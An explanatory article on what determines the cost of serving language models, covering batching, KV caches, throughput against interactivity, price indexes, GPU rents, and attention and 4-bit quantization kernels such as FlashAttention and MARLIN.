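# How much serving-system and kernel engineering has lowered the cost of running language models

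## What does it cost to generate a token?

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to answer requests. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the price of inference at a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year. Chip makers sell faster processors, AI companies build smaller models that match older large ones, competition can squeeze profit margins, and engineers keep improving the software that runs the models. To work out how much of the fall is due to that software, we first need to know what a provider pays for when a model generates text.

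### How a model generates text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. The model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. A mid-sized model has about 30 billion of them. To predict the next token, a computer multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by these weights, layer after layer.

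Most providers do this on GPUs, processors that carry out many thousands of arithmetic operations at once. A GPU's arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can perform per second, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move from its main memory to the units that do the arithmetic. The weights of a large model take up gigabytes and do not fit in the small, fast storage beside those units, so the GPU has to read them from main memory again for every step. The work is memory-bound if the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, and compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer.

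A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so it reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, and its speed is limited by arithmetic. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that each decode step moves a great deal of data to do the arithmetic for a single token. Decode is therefore usually memory-bound.

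Part of that data is the KV cache. When a model processes a token, its attention layers compare that token with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The cache keeps these in memory so the GPU doesn't have to recompute them at every step. It grows with the length of the conversation, and each user needs a separate one, while all users can share the same weights.

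Two layers of software control all this. A kernel is a program that runs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, and generating one token can take thousands of kernels launched one after another. The serving system is the layer above the kernels, and it schedules requests, manages memory and runs the model for many users. Widely used serving systems include the open-source vLLM and SGLang, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

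### From an hourly bill to a cost per token

A GPU costs roughly the same per hour however many tokens it produces. The cost of a token is therefore the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the tokens it produces in an hour. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the formula that this semiconductor research firm uses for its public benchmark, InferenceX:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per GPU × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU)

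The testing firm Artificial Analysis and the chip maker NVIDIA calculate the cost of a token the same way. For the hourly cost, a provider can use a rental price or an estimate of what it costs to own and run the machine. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, lists NVIDIA's H100 at about $2.00 an hour and the newer H200 at about $2.60. According to *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), electricity and data-centre rent typically make up less than 20% of the cost of ownership, and the largest part is the chip maker's profit margin.

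The cost per token also depends on how many tokens the GPU generates per hour, as an idealised example shows. A model with 30 billion weights, stored in 8 bits (one byte) each, occupies 30 GB. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 9 milliseconds. A single user with the GPU to herself gets one token per pass, or about 112 tokens a second. That is roughly 400,000 tokens an hour, so if the GPU costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $5.

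When 64 users share the GPU, the serving system puts their requests into one batch, and each reading of the weights yields 64 tokens, one for each user. A step still takes 9 milliseconds as long as memory reading is what limits speed. Output rises to about 7,150 tokens a second, and the cost drops to about 8 cents per million tokens with the same chip and model.

A batch of 64 is still memory-bound. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 60 billion operations for this model. At roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about an H100's rated speed, 64 tokens need just under 2 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the GPU's arithmetic units sit idle for most of the 9 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. The two times become equal at a batch of about 300, where the cost reaches about 1.7 cents per million tokens. Larger batches don't reduce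 it further. NVIDIA's documentation describes the same pattern, in which total output rises with the number of requests until they saturate the GPU's computing capacity, after which output can decline.

Real servers do much worse than 8 cents, because the example leaves out cache reads, prefill and idle time. Some plausible assumptions give a sense of the size of each:

- **Cache reads.** Suppose each token of context adds 0.1 MB to the KV cache and each of the 64 conversations holds 4,000 tokens on average. The caches then add 25.6 GB to what the GPU must read at every step, nearly as much as the weights. A step takes 16.6 milliseconds.
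- **Prefill.** If a 1,000-token answer follows a 3,500-token prompt, processing that prompt takes about 0.1 seconds of GPU time even at full arithmetic speed. The answer's share of the decode steps takes about 0.26 seconds.
- **Idle time.** Demand varies over the day, and the GPU costs money at night too. Suppose it has work 40% of the time.

| Case | Output tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million output tokens |
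|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 112 | 112 | $4.98 |
| 64 users, weights only | 7,150 | 112 | $0.08 |
| With cache reads | 3,860 | 60 | $0.14 |
| With prefill as well | 2,740 | 43 | $0.20 |
| With the GPU idle 60% of the time | 1,100 | 43 | $0.51 |

The last figure is more than six times the idealised one, and it still assumes that kernels run at the hardware's limits. Much of serving engineering tries to narrow the gaps between these rows. For example, continuous batching and paged caches help keep batches full, and quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) reduces how much data the GPU has to read.

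The single-user figure is also optimistic, because it leaves out latency. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, did the same bandwidth calculation for GLM-5, a large open model that uses only part of its weights for each token. In a 4-bit format, generating each token requires reading about 21 GB. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes per second, which would allow about 3,047 tokens a second for one user. The fastest result they list from a conventional serving system, with short prompts, is 256 tokens a second. They attribute the gap to the time spent starting and synchronising each kernel and waiting for the first bytes from memory. These delays dominate when a whole step should last only a third of a millisecond. They also note that bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while memory latency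 has not improved at all.

So software can matter even when requests can't be batched. TileRT, a system that combines the whole decode phase into one continuously running kernel, reached 494 tokens a second on eight B200 GPUs, even though it used an 8-bit format, which requires reading twice as many bytes per weight as a 4-bit one. It can serve only one request at a time on those GPUs.

### Speed for one user against output for all

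In the table, adding cache reads raised the cost and cut each user's speed from 112 tokens a second to 60. A larger batch generally produces more tokens in total but delivers them to each user more slowly, because every extra request adds a cache to read and more arithmetic to do.

Throughput is the total rate at which a system generates tokens, usually measured in tokens per second per GPU, and interactivity is the rate for each user. At 50 tokens a second per user, a new token appears about every 20 milliseconds, as SemiAnalysis points out. Interactivity does not include the wait before the first token, which can be long if the prompt is long or the server is busy.

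An operator who wants higher interactivity can make the batch smaller or spread the model over more GPUs, so that each reads a smaller part of the weights. Both reduce the throughput of each GPU. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues chart, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second for each user cuts throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the cost per million tokens would rise from about 9 cents to $2.78.

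Those tokens probably include input as well as output, though the sources are not clear about this. Shan and colleagues define throughput as the tokens a system "produces", which sounds like output alone. But elsewhere they credit TileRT with 160 "total" tokens per second per GPU while it serves one user at 340 tokens a second on eight GPUs. That user receives only 42.5 tokens per second per GPU, so the rest must be input. The benchmark's other documentation fits this reading. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists token throughput per chip separately from input and output throughput. In a sample record in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX API reference*, with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the energy per "total" token is exactly half the energy per output token, as it would be if the total counted both.

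The 5,900 and 200 figures therefore probably include prompt tokens. If prompts and answers were equally long, output would be half of each figure. With 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, another of the benchmark's standard workloads, output would be a ninth. The thirtyfold ratio holds in either case if both ends of the curve use the same workload, but 9 cents is probably not the cost of a million generated tokens.

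The same benchmark's raw results give the number of GPUs, the number of simultaneous requests and the speed of each, which is enough to check output alone. *Calculating Watt-hours per query from InferenceMAX results*, by the blogger asb, collects runs from December 2025 of DeepSeek R1, a large open reasoning model, on NVIDIA's GB200 system. In one run, 12 GPUs handled 4,300 requests at 19 tokens a second each, which is at most 6,800 output tokens per second per GPU. In another, 36 GPUs handled four requests at 275 tokens a second each, or about 31 per GPU. Output per GPU falls very steeply at the fast end of the curve. Between these two runs it dropped more than 200-fold while the speed of each request rose 14-fold, even though the faster run used speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little computation and checks them in one pass.

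A claim that new software or a new chip is "ten times cheaper" thus means little without the interactivity at which it was measured. Chen and colleagues give the example of a GPU with four times the throughput of its rival at 5 tokens a second per user, which is too slow for practical use. Which of two systems is cheaper can also change with interactivity. In tests by Patel and colleagues, each GPU in a 72-GPU GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server at 60 tokens a second per user. At 130, the rack had almost no advantage in output and cost more per token.

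### Serving cost and price

What the operator spends to produce tokens is the serving cost. What it charges is the price, and the two can move separately.

Patel and colleagues report that in early 2026 the cloud company Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1, at about 36 tokens a second per user. From benchmark results at a similar speed, they estimated serving costs of at most $0.226 per million input tokens and $2.955 per million output tokens. The output estimate is about thirteen times the input estimate because decode produces output tokens one step at a time, while prefill handles input tokens in parallel.

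The estimates imply gross margins of up to 83% on input and 45% on output. They assume that Crusoe uses H200s or better with the best available serving techniques, and they leave out idle time, which could lower the margins considerably. For requests with eight input tokens per output token, Crusoe's revenue would cover the estimated hardware cost only if its GPUs were busy at least 29% of the time. Actual costs could also be lower than estimated, because a real service can often reuse work between requests that begin with the same text, and the benchmark does not. The margins are therefore rough guesses, but it is hard to conclude from these numbers that Crusoe charges only slightly more than its costs.

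Prices also depend on the speed a customer buys. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 offered the same model at roughly 2.5 times the speed for around 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues argue that this can be done on existing hardware by moving to a different point on the throughput–interactivity curve. However, prices across the market do not follow a single curve. Nebius, another cloud company, sold DeepSeek R1 in a 4-bit format at 167 tokens a second for $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. That is more than four times Crusoe's speed for an 11% higher output price. Different number formats, serving techniques and margins can all contribute to such a gap, and the price list does not show how much each contributes.

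### What can make the price fall

For a customer with a job to do, such as fixing a bug or summarising a contract, the price comes down to one line:

price per task = hourly hardware cost ÷ tokens per hour × tokens per task × markup

The markup is the price divided by the serving cost. Five kinds of change can lower the result:

- Cheaper hardware, meaning a lower hourly cost for the same speed or more speed for the same money. A chip maker that accepts a thinner margin on its GPUs has this effect too.
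- Better serving software, including kernels, which gets more tokens per hour from the same chip running the same model.
- A cheaper model that performs as well with fewer weights, or with fewer of them in use for each token.
- Fewer tokens per task, if a model reaches the same answer with less text.
- A thinner margin for the company selling the tokens.

These factors multiply, so if each of the five halved the price, it would fall 32-fold. If hardware, software and models each become twice as good, the price falls eightfold, and if the seller also cuts its gross margin from 60% to 40%, it falls twelvefold. Percentages are a poor way to divide the credit, because the dollars saved by each improvement depend on which ones came before it. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, hardware, software and models each account for a third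 of the eightfold fall.

A GPU with more memory can hold more caches and so run larger batches, but only if the serving system can fill those batches. Similarly, a chip that can calculate with 4-bit numbers doesn't make arithmetic cheaper until someone writes 4-bit kernels for it.

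## How fast have prices fallen, and by which measure?

Estimates of how fast inference gets cheaper run from less than twofold a year to 900-fold. Much of the spread arises because people measure different things:

- The list price per token is what a provider charges for a named model.
- The average price paid is what customers spend divided by the tokens they use, across all the models they choose.
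- The price per token at a fixed score belongs to the cheapest model that reaches a given result on a benchmark, which is a standard test.
- The cost of the whole benchmark at a fixed score also counts how many tokens the model needs to finish the test.

Both fixed-score measures are quality-adjusted prices. They follow the lowest price of a given level of performance, whichever model supplies it.

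### Price per token at a fixed score

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, identified the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021 the only one was OpenAI's GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B reached that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. But GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion, so even without better software, the GPU had almost 60 times fewer weights to read at each decode step.

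In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025), the research group Epoch AI applied the idea more widely, to six benchmarks covering knowledge, science, maths, coding and human preference. Whenever a model set a record on a benchmark, Epoch took that score as a threshold and picked out each later model that reached it at a new lowest price. If there were at least four such prices, Epoch fitted a straight line to their logarithms over time. Each price is a weighted average of the input and output rates, with input counting three times as much as output.

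The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell by a factor of 40 a year.

Epoch wrote that it was less clear whether the fastest rates, which all began after January 2024, would persist. The 900-fold rate also appears to come from GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, for which there are only four prices over seven months of 2024: $7.50 for GPT-4o in May, $6.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, $2.19 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September and $0.12 for Microsoft's small Phi 4 in December. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and the annual rate extrapolates that pace to a full year. Without Phi 4, the next cheaper models in the data would take its place, and the same method would give a rate of roughly 150-fold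 a year. The slowest rates come from GPT-3.5-level scores, which Epoch could follow for a year and a half.

Every step in that list is a switch to a different model, so the price of reaching a fixed score doesn't show how much of the fall came from better serving software and how much from smaller or better-trained models. Epoch did not try to model the causes, but it looked for shrinking profit margins and found no clear evidence of them.

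### Cost of running the whole benchmark

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they can have a low price per token but a high cost per answer. Epoch excluded them for that reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) included them in *The Price of Progress* by calculating the cost of running the whole test. They gathered archived Artificial Analysis price pages from April 2024 to November 2025, took the lowest input and output prices for each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch's benchmark runs. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices from 93 models, and their smallest, for the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, has 21 prices from 19 models.

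They then estimated this regression for each benchmark:

log(cost of the run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. If c is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main sample excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

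| Benchmark | Yearly fall, main sample | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that prices rose.

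The paper gives three reasons why its figure is so much lower than Epoch's. It counts all the tokens a model uses, and that number has grown. Its analysis starts in April 2024, so it misses what may have been unusually fast declines in the technology's first years. It also includes nearly ten times as many models in each fit.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with Epoch's results. When Epoch excluded data from before 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so prices fell more slowly in the earlier years. The first reason probably matters mainly for reasoning models. Epoch found similar declines in token prices and in the cost of whole evaluations, and the largest gap it reported was between 400-fold and 200-fold a year.

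The measured rate of decline also depends on which models and scores are included. Gundlach and colleagues' main regression fits one rate to all levels of performance. When they split GPQA Diamond into score ranges, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest range but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. An average over all the ranges will be well below the fastest trends that Epoch picked out.

The cost of always using the best model has gone up. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the top-scoring model of the day on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, although the trend rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The two trends are compatible. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next gain in score takes 100 times as much of it, reaching the new record costs 10 times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at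 a high setting on the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

Of these measures, the cost of running a whole benchmark is the closest to what a customer pays for a finished job. It combines everything that can lower that price, so Gundlach and colleagues need further assumptions to separate the effects of hardware, competition and algorithms. It also doesn't account for speed, because they use the cheapest provider for each model, which may be slow.

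### The price cuts of 2026

Their data end in November 2025. The timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) shows that list prices fell steeply in the summer of 2026. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
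| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
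| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

Anthropic also made the introductory price of Claude Sonnet 5, $2 for input and $10 for output, permanent in August.

Most rows are new models, so their prices don't isolate the effect of engineering. OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, five weeks after announcing the model, is more informative. Companies seldom reprice a closed model after release, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data. Unless OpenAI also changed the model, the cut can't be due to a smaller model, and a wholesale move to new chips in five weeks is unlikely. The likely explanations are therefore better serving software, a thinner margin, or both. Competition clearly played a part. Woolf notes that at its old price Luna would have done worse than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

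Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 takes less computation to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. That suggests a real fall in serving cost, though the saving could come from the model's design or from the software that runs it.

The cache-read prices in the table's last column matter more than they seem to, because an AI agent sends the whole conversation again at each step of a task. The serving system can keep the KV cache from the previous step and skip most of the prefill, and providers charge the much lower cache-read rate for the repeated text. Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but its cache reads cost $0.25 instead of $1.

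Woolf puts cache reads at 96 to 99% of "token expenditure" in coding agents, and infers that this change made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use. That estimate is right if the share is measured in dollars, but the saving is smaller if it is measured in tokens. For example, if 97% of tokens are cache reads, 2% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens cost $1.67 on Fable 5 and $0.94 on Fable 5.1, a saving of 44%.

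Gundlach and colleagues could not measure a change like this because they had no historical cache prices. They left cached tokens out of their GPQA Diamond costs and used current cache prices for SWE-bench Verified.

### The average price paid

Two public indexes track what customers pay. Ramp, a corporate-spending company, divides what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic by the number of tokens they use. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* covers more than 300 open and closed models and weights their prices by usage. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports the peak of each index and how far it had fallen by October.

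| 2026 | Silicon Data, per million tokens | Ramp, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | $2.07 (late May) | $1.22 (late February) |
| Around 1 September | $0.97 | $0.68 |
| Late October | about $0.95 | about $0.63 |
| 21 November | $0.65 | |

The Silicon Data reading for 31 August comes from the Chinese news service 财联社's *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026), and Ramp's September figure comes from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). That figure was a 41% fall from a peak of $1.15 in March. Ramp's October figures show a higher and earlier peak, which suggests that Ramp has since revised the series. By 21 November the Silicon Data index was 69% below its peak, after losing almost a fifth of its value in the preceding week. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the volume-weighted average price fell 39% between October and November.

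These averages are poor guides to engineering progress because they also change when customers use the models differently. At GPT-5.5's list prices, which were the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, a chat request with 3,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output costs 4.5 cents, or $11.25 per million tokens. An agent's step with 97,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and 1,000 of output costs 8.9 cents, or about $0.89 per million. The agent's step costs about twice as much as the chat request, but its average price per token is about one-thirteenth as high.

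Ramp found that businesses paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 in April and $2.31 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is a much older model with far lower list prices. Heavier caching on GPT-5.5 probably explains the difference. Caching saves computation, so part of the difference reflects serving technique, but the average also depends on how often agents resend the same text.

The average price also depends on the mix of models customers use. In the same April data, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.00 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $0.40. A company that cuts Opus from 80% to 40% of its use, with Haiku making up the rest, sees its average fall from $0.88 to $0.64, although neither price has changed. A change in the mix can also raise the average. The Silicon Data index nearly doubled between its launch in December 2025 and its May peak, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI行情乍現令人不安訊號*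 (2026). Customers presumably moved to more expensive models, since serving is unlikely to have become half as efficient.

Analysts disagree about what drove the later fall. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Phillips that it came partly from customers moving work from frontier models to open ones, and partly from price cuts by the large AI companies. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian gives open models little weight, because only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use them. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a switch to other companies' open models can't lower it directly. Its fall must come from those two companies' price cuts, their cheaper models, or caching.

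Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that between 1 August and early September OpenAI's average price fell 38%, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents. Over roughly the same weeks, the most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45%.

A price index based on finished work would avoid some of these problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, but running all the tests cost $3,357 on GPT-5.5 and $4,685 on Opus (Tunguz, 2026).

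### GPU rents have risen

GPU rents have risen even as token prices have fallen. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reports in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* that Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour for an H100 (17%) and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200 (19%). On the computing marketplace Ornn, the H100's hourly rent reached $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month. The Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) links that rise to a shortage of newer chips, which sent buyers back to the H100, on sale since 2022.

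The exact rental price of an H100 is uncertain. In mid-October it was $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Silicon Data's figure for 21 November was $3.10. All three are well above the $2.00 that GMI Cloud lists.

When GPU rents rise, a fall in token prices can't come from cheaper rent. Suppose a company pays 20% more per GPU-hour and halves its price for the same model. Either each GPU now produces 2.4 times as many tokens per hour, or the company has cut its markup by a factor of 2.4, or a combination of the two explains the drop.

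The newer B200 rents for a little over twice as much as an H100 on Silicon Data's figures, so it lowers the cost per token only if it produces more than that many times the tokens in the same time. Large AI companies may not pay the current market rate, because they may own their GPUs or rent them on long contracts.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, interprets the divergence between token prices and GPU rents as a squeeze on the industry's profits. But the two could also diverge with margins intact if engineers were getting many more tokens out of each GPU. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring how many more tokens a given chip produces when only the software changes.

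## How much do attention and low-precision kernels save?

An engineer can replace a kernel without changing the chip, the model or the rest of the serving system, so kernels are a good place to measure what software alone contributes. When a language model runs, the GPU spends most of its time multiplying by the model's weights and computing attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones. Engineers have sped up attention mainly by moving less data, and the weight multiplications mainly by storing numbers in fewer bits.

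### How a fused attention kernel works

For each token, an attention layer calculates a query as well as the key and value that go into the KV cache. Each typically consists of 128 numbers. A layer has several attention heads, which do the same calculation side by side on different numbers. If Q, K and V are tables with one row per token and d numbers per row, a head computes

S = QKᵀ ÷ √d

P = softmax(S)

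O = PV

Each entry of S is a score for how well one token's query matches another token's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row. A token's output is the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. Language models use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half the scores are unnecessary.

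S and P grow with the square of the number of tokens, while Q, K and V grow only linearly. For an 8,192-token prompt, the scores of a single head take 134 MB in a 16-bit format, far more than fits in the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. A standard implementation therefore runs three kernels in turn, and the arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data. The first kernel writes S to the GPU's main memory, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P.

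Kernel fusion means combining several operations into one kernel so that the intermediate results never leave the chip. A fused attention kernel works through the tables in blocks, or tiles:

1. It loads a block of queries, such as 128 tokens' worth, into fast memory.
2. It loads a block of keys and values.
3. It computes the scores for that pair of blocks, uses them to update some running totals, and discards them.
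4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining keys and values, and then writes only the finished output to main memory.

Softmax makes this harder, because it needs the total of the whole row. It also needs the row's largest score, which programs subtract from every score so that the exponentials don't overflow. The fused kernel gets around this with three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the sum of values multiplied by their exponentials (a). For each new block of scores s and values v, it computes

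m′ = max(m, largest s in the block)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

a′ = e^(m − m′) × a + Σ e^(s − m′) × v

The output is a ÷ ℓ after the last block. Suppose a query has scores of 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first block of two, m is 3, ℓ is 1.135 and a is 21.35. The next block contains a larger score, 4, so the kernel multiplies both sums by e^(3 − 4), or 0.368, before it adds the new terms. It ends with ℓ = 1.553 and a = 43.27, so the output is 27.86. Softmax over all four scores at once gives the same answer, apart from possible rounding differences, because the rescaling is algebraically exact.

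In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on an A100, NVIDIA's leading GPU at the time, with attention of the size used in a medium GPT-2 model. The fused kernel cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It was almost six times as fast even though it did 13% more arithmetic to recalculate scores that the standard version stores during training.

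### Four versions for three generations of chips

| Version | GPU | Share of the chip's rated speed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 25–40% | 2–4× over standard attention |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% | about 2× over the first version |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% | 1.5–2× over FlashAttention-2 |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | up to 71% | 1.1–1.3× over NVIDIA's cuDNN 9.13 library |

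The later versions mostly deal with arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second in its matrix units but only 19.5 trillion elsewhere. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) therefore removes some of the other operations, for example by dividing by ℓ once at the end instead of after every block. It also spreads each long sequence over more of the GPU.

The H100 can load data, multiply matrices and calculate exponentials at the same time. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability by having one group of threads calculate exponentials while another multiplies matrices. In one test, this alternation raised the speed from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion. The best 16-bit result was 740 trillion. FlashAttention-2 had reached only 35% of the H100's rated speed.

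On the B200, each processing unit multiplies matrices twice as fast per clock cycle as on the H100 but calculates exponentials no faster. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. On an H100, the matrix multiplications would have taken twice as long as the exponentials. The kernel relieves the bottleneck by calculating some exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units, and the error after rounding to 16 bits is practically the same. It reaches 1,613 trillion operations a second.

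FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a widely used GPU programming language, but at most 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has since added many of the same techniques to its library, which now performs about as well as FlashAttention-4. How much a new kernel saves therefore depends heavily on the kernel it replaces.

A provider that runs old kernels on new chips can lose a lot of speed. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200. FlashAttention-2 does, but *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured it at about 400 trillion operations a second, less than a fifth of the chip's rating. A kernel written with NVIDIA's newer CUDA Tile tools reached 1,007 trillion on the same chip. But on the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell chip, the CUDA Tile kernel ran at 53% of FlashAttention-2's speed.

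16-bit attention has little room left for improvement, since a kernel at 71% of the rated speed can become at most 1.4 times as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that improved on FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average over 24 cases. But those cases include the backward pass, which is used only in training, and attention without the causal restriction. In the causal forward pass, which a language model uses to process a prompt, the new kernel was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4.

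All these tests process many queries at once, as prefill and training do. In decode, each conversation has only one new query, so its scores form a single row, and keeping that row out of main memory saves very little. Reading the KV cache takes most of the time. *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (2025) reports an attention kernel that uses up to 95% of the memory bandwidth with a 16-bit cache. A kernel that close to the limit can get much faster only by reading fewer bytes.

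### 4-bit weights

Weight-only quantization reduces the bytes a kernel has to read by storing the weights as 4-bit integers, with a scale shared by each group of, say, 128. The kernel reads the packed weights, converts them back to 16 bits on the chip, and multiplies them by 16-bit activations, the numbers that represent the text. A separate conversion kernel would have to write the 16-bit weights to main memory, which would undo the reduction. *MARLIN* (Frantar, Castro and colleagues, 2024) fuses the conversion into the multiplication and overlaps it with loading the next weights. Its kernel gets close to the ideal fourfold speedup at batches of up to 16 to 32 tokens, while earlier kernels did so only at one or two.

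The fourfold limit comes from the number of bytes the GPU reads per token. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per weight and 15 GB at 4 bits. The table below assumes an ideal H100 that reads 3.35 terabytes per second and does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It ignores caches and quantization scales. Each step takes as long as the slower of the reading and the arithmetic.

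| Batch | GB read per token, 16-bit | GB read per token, 4-bit | Step, 16-bit | Step, 4-bit | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 15 | 17.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.0× |
| 16 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 17.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.0× |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 17.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.0× |
| 128 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 17.9 ms | 7.8 ms | 2.3× |
| 256 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 17.9 ms | 15.5 ms | 1.2× |
| 512 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 31.1 ms | 31.1 ms | 1.0× |

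At a batch size of 512, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights in either format. The arithmetic is 16-bit in both cases, so the smaller weights no longer save time.

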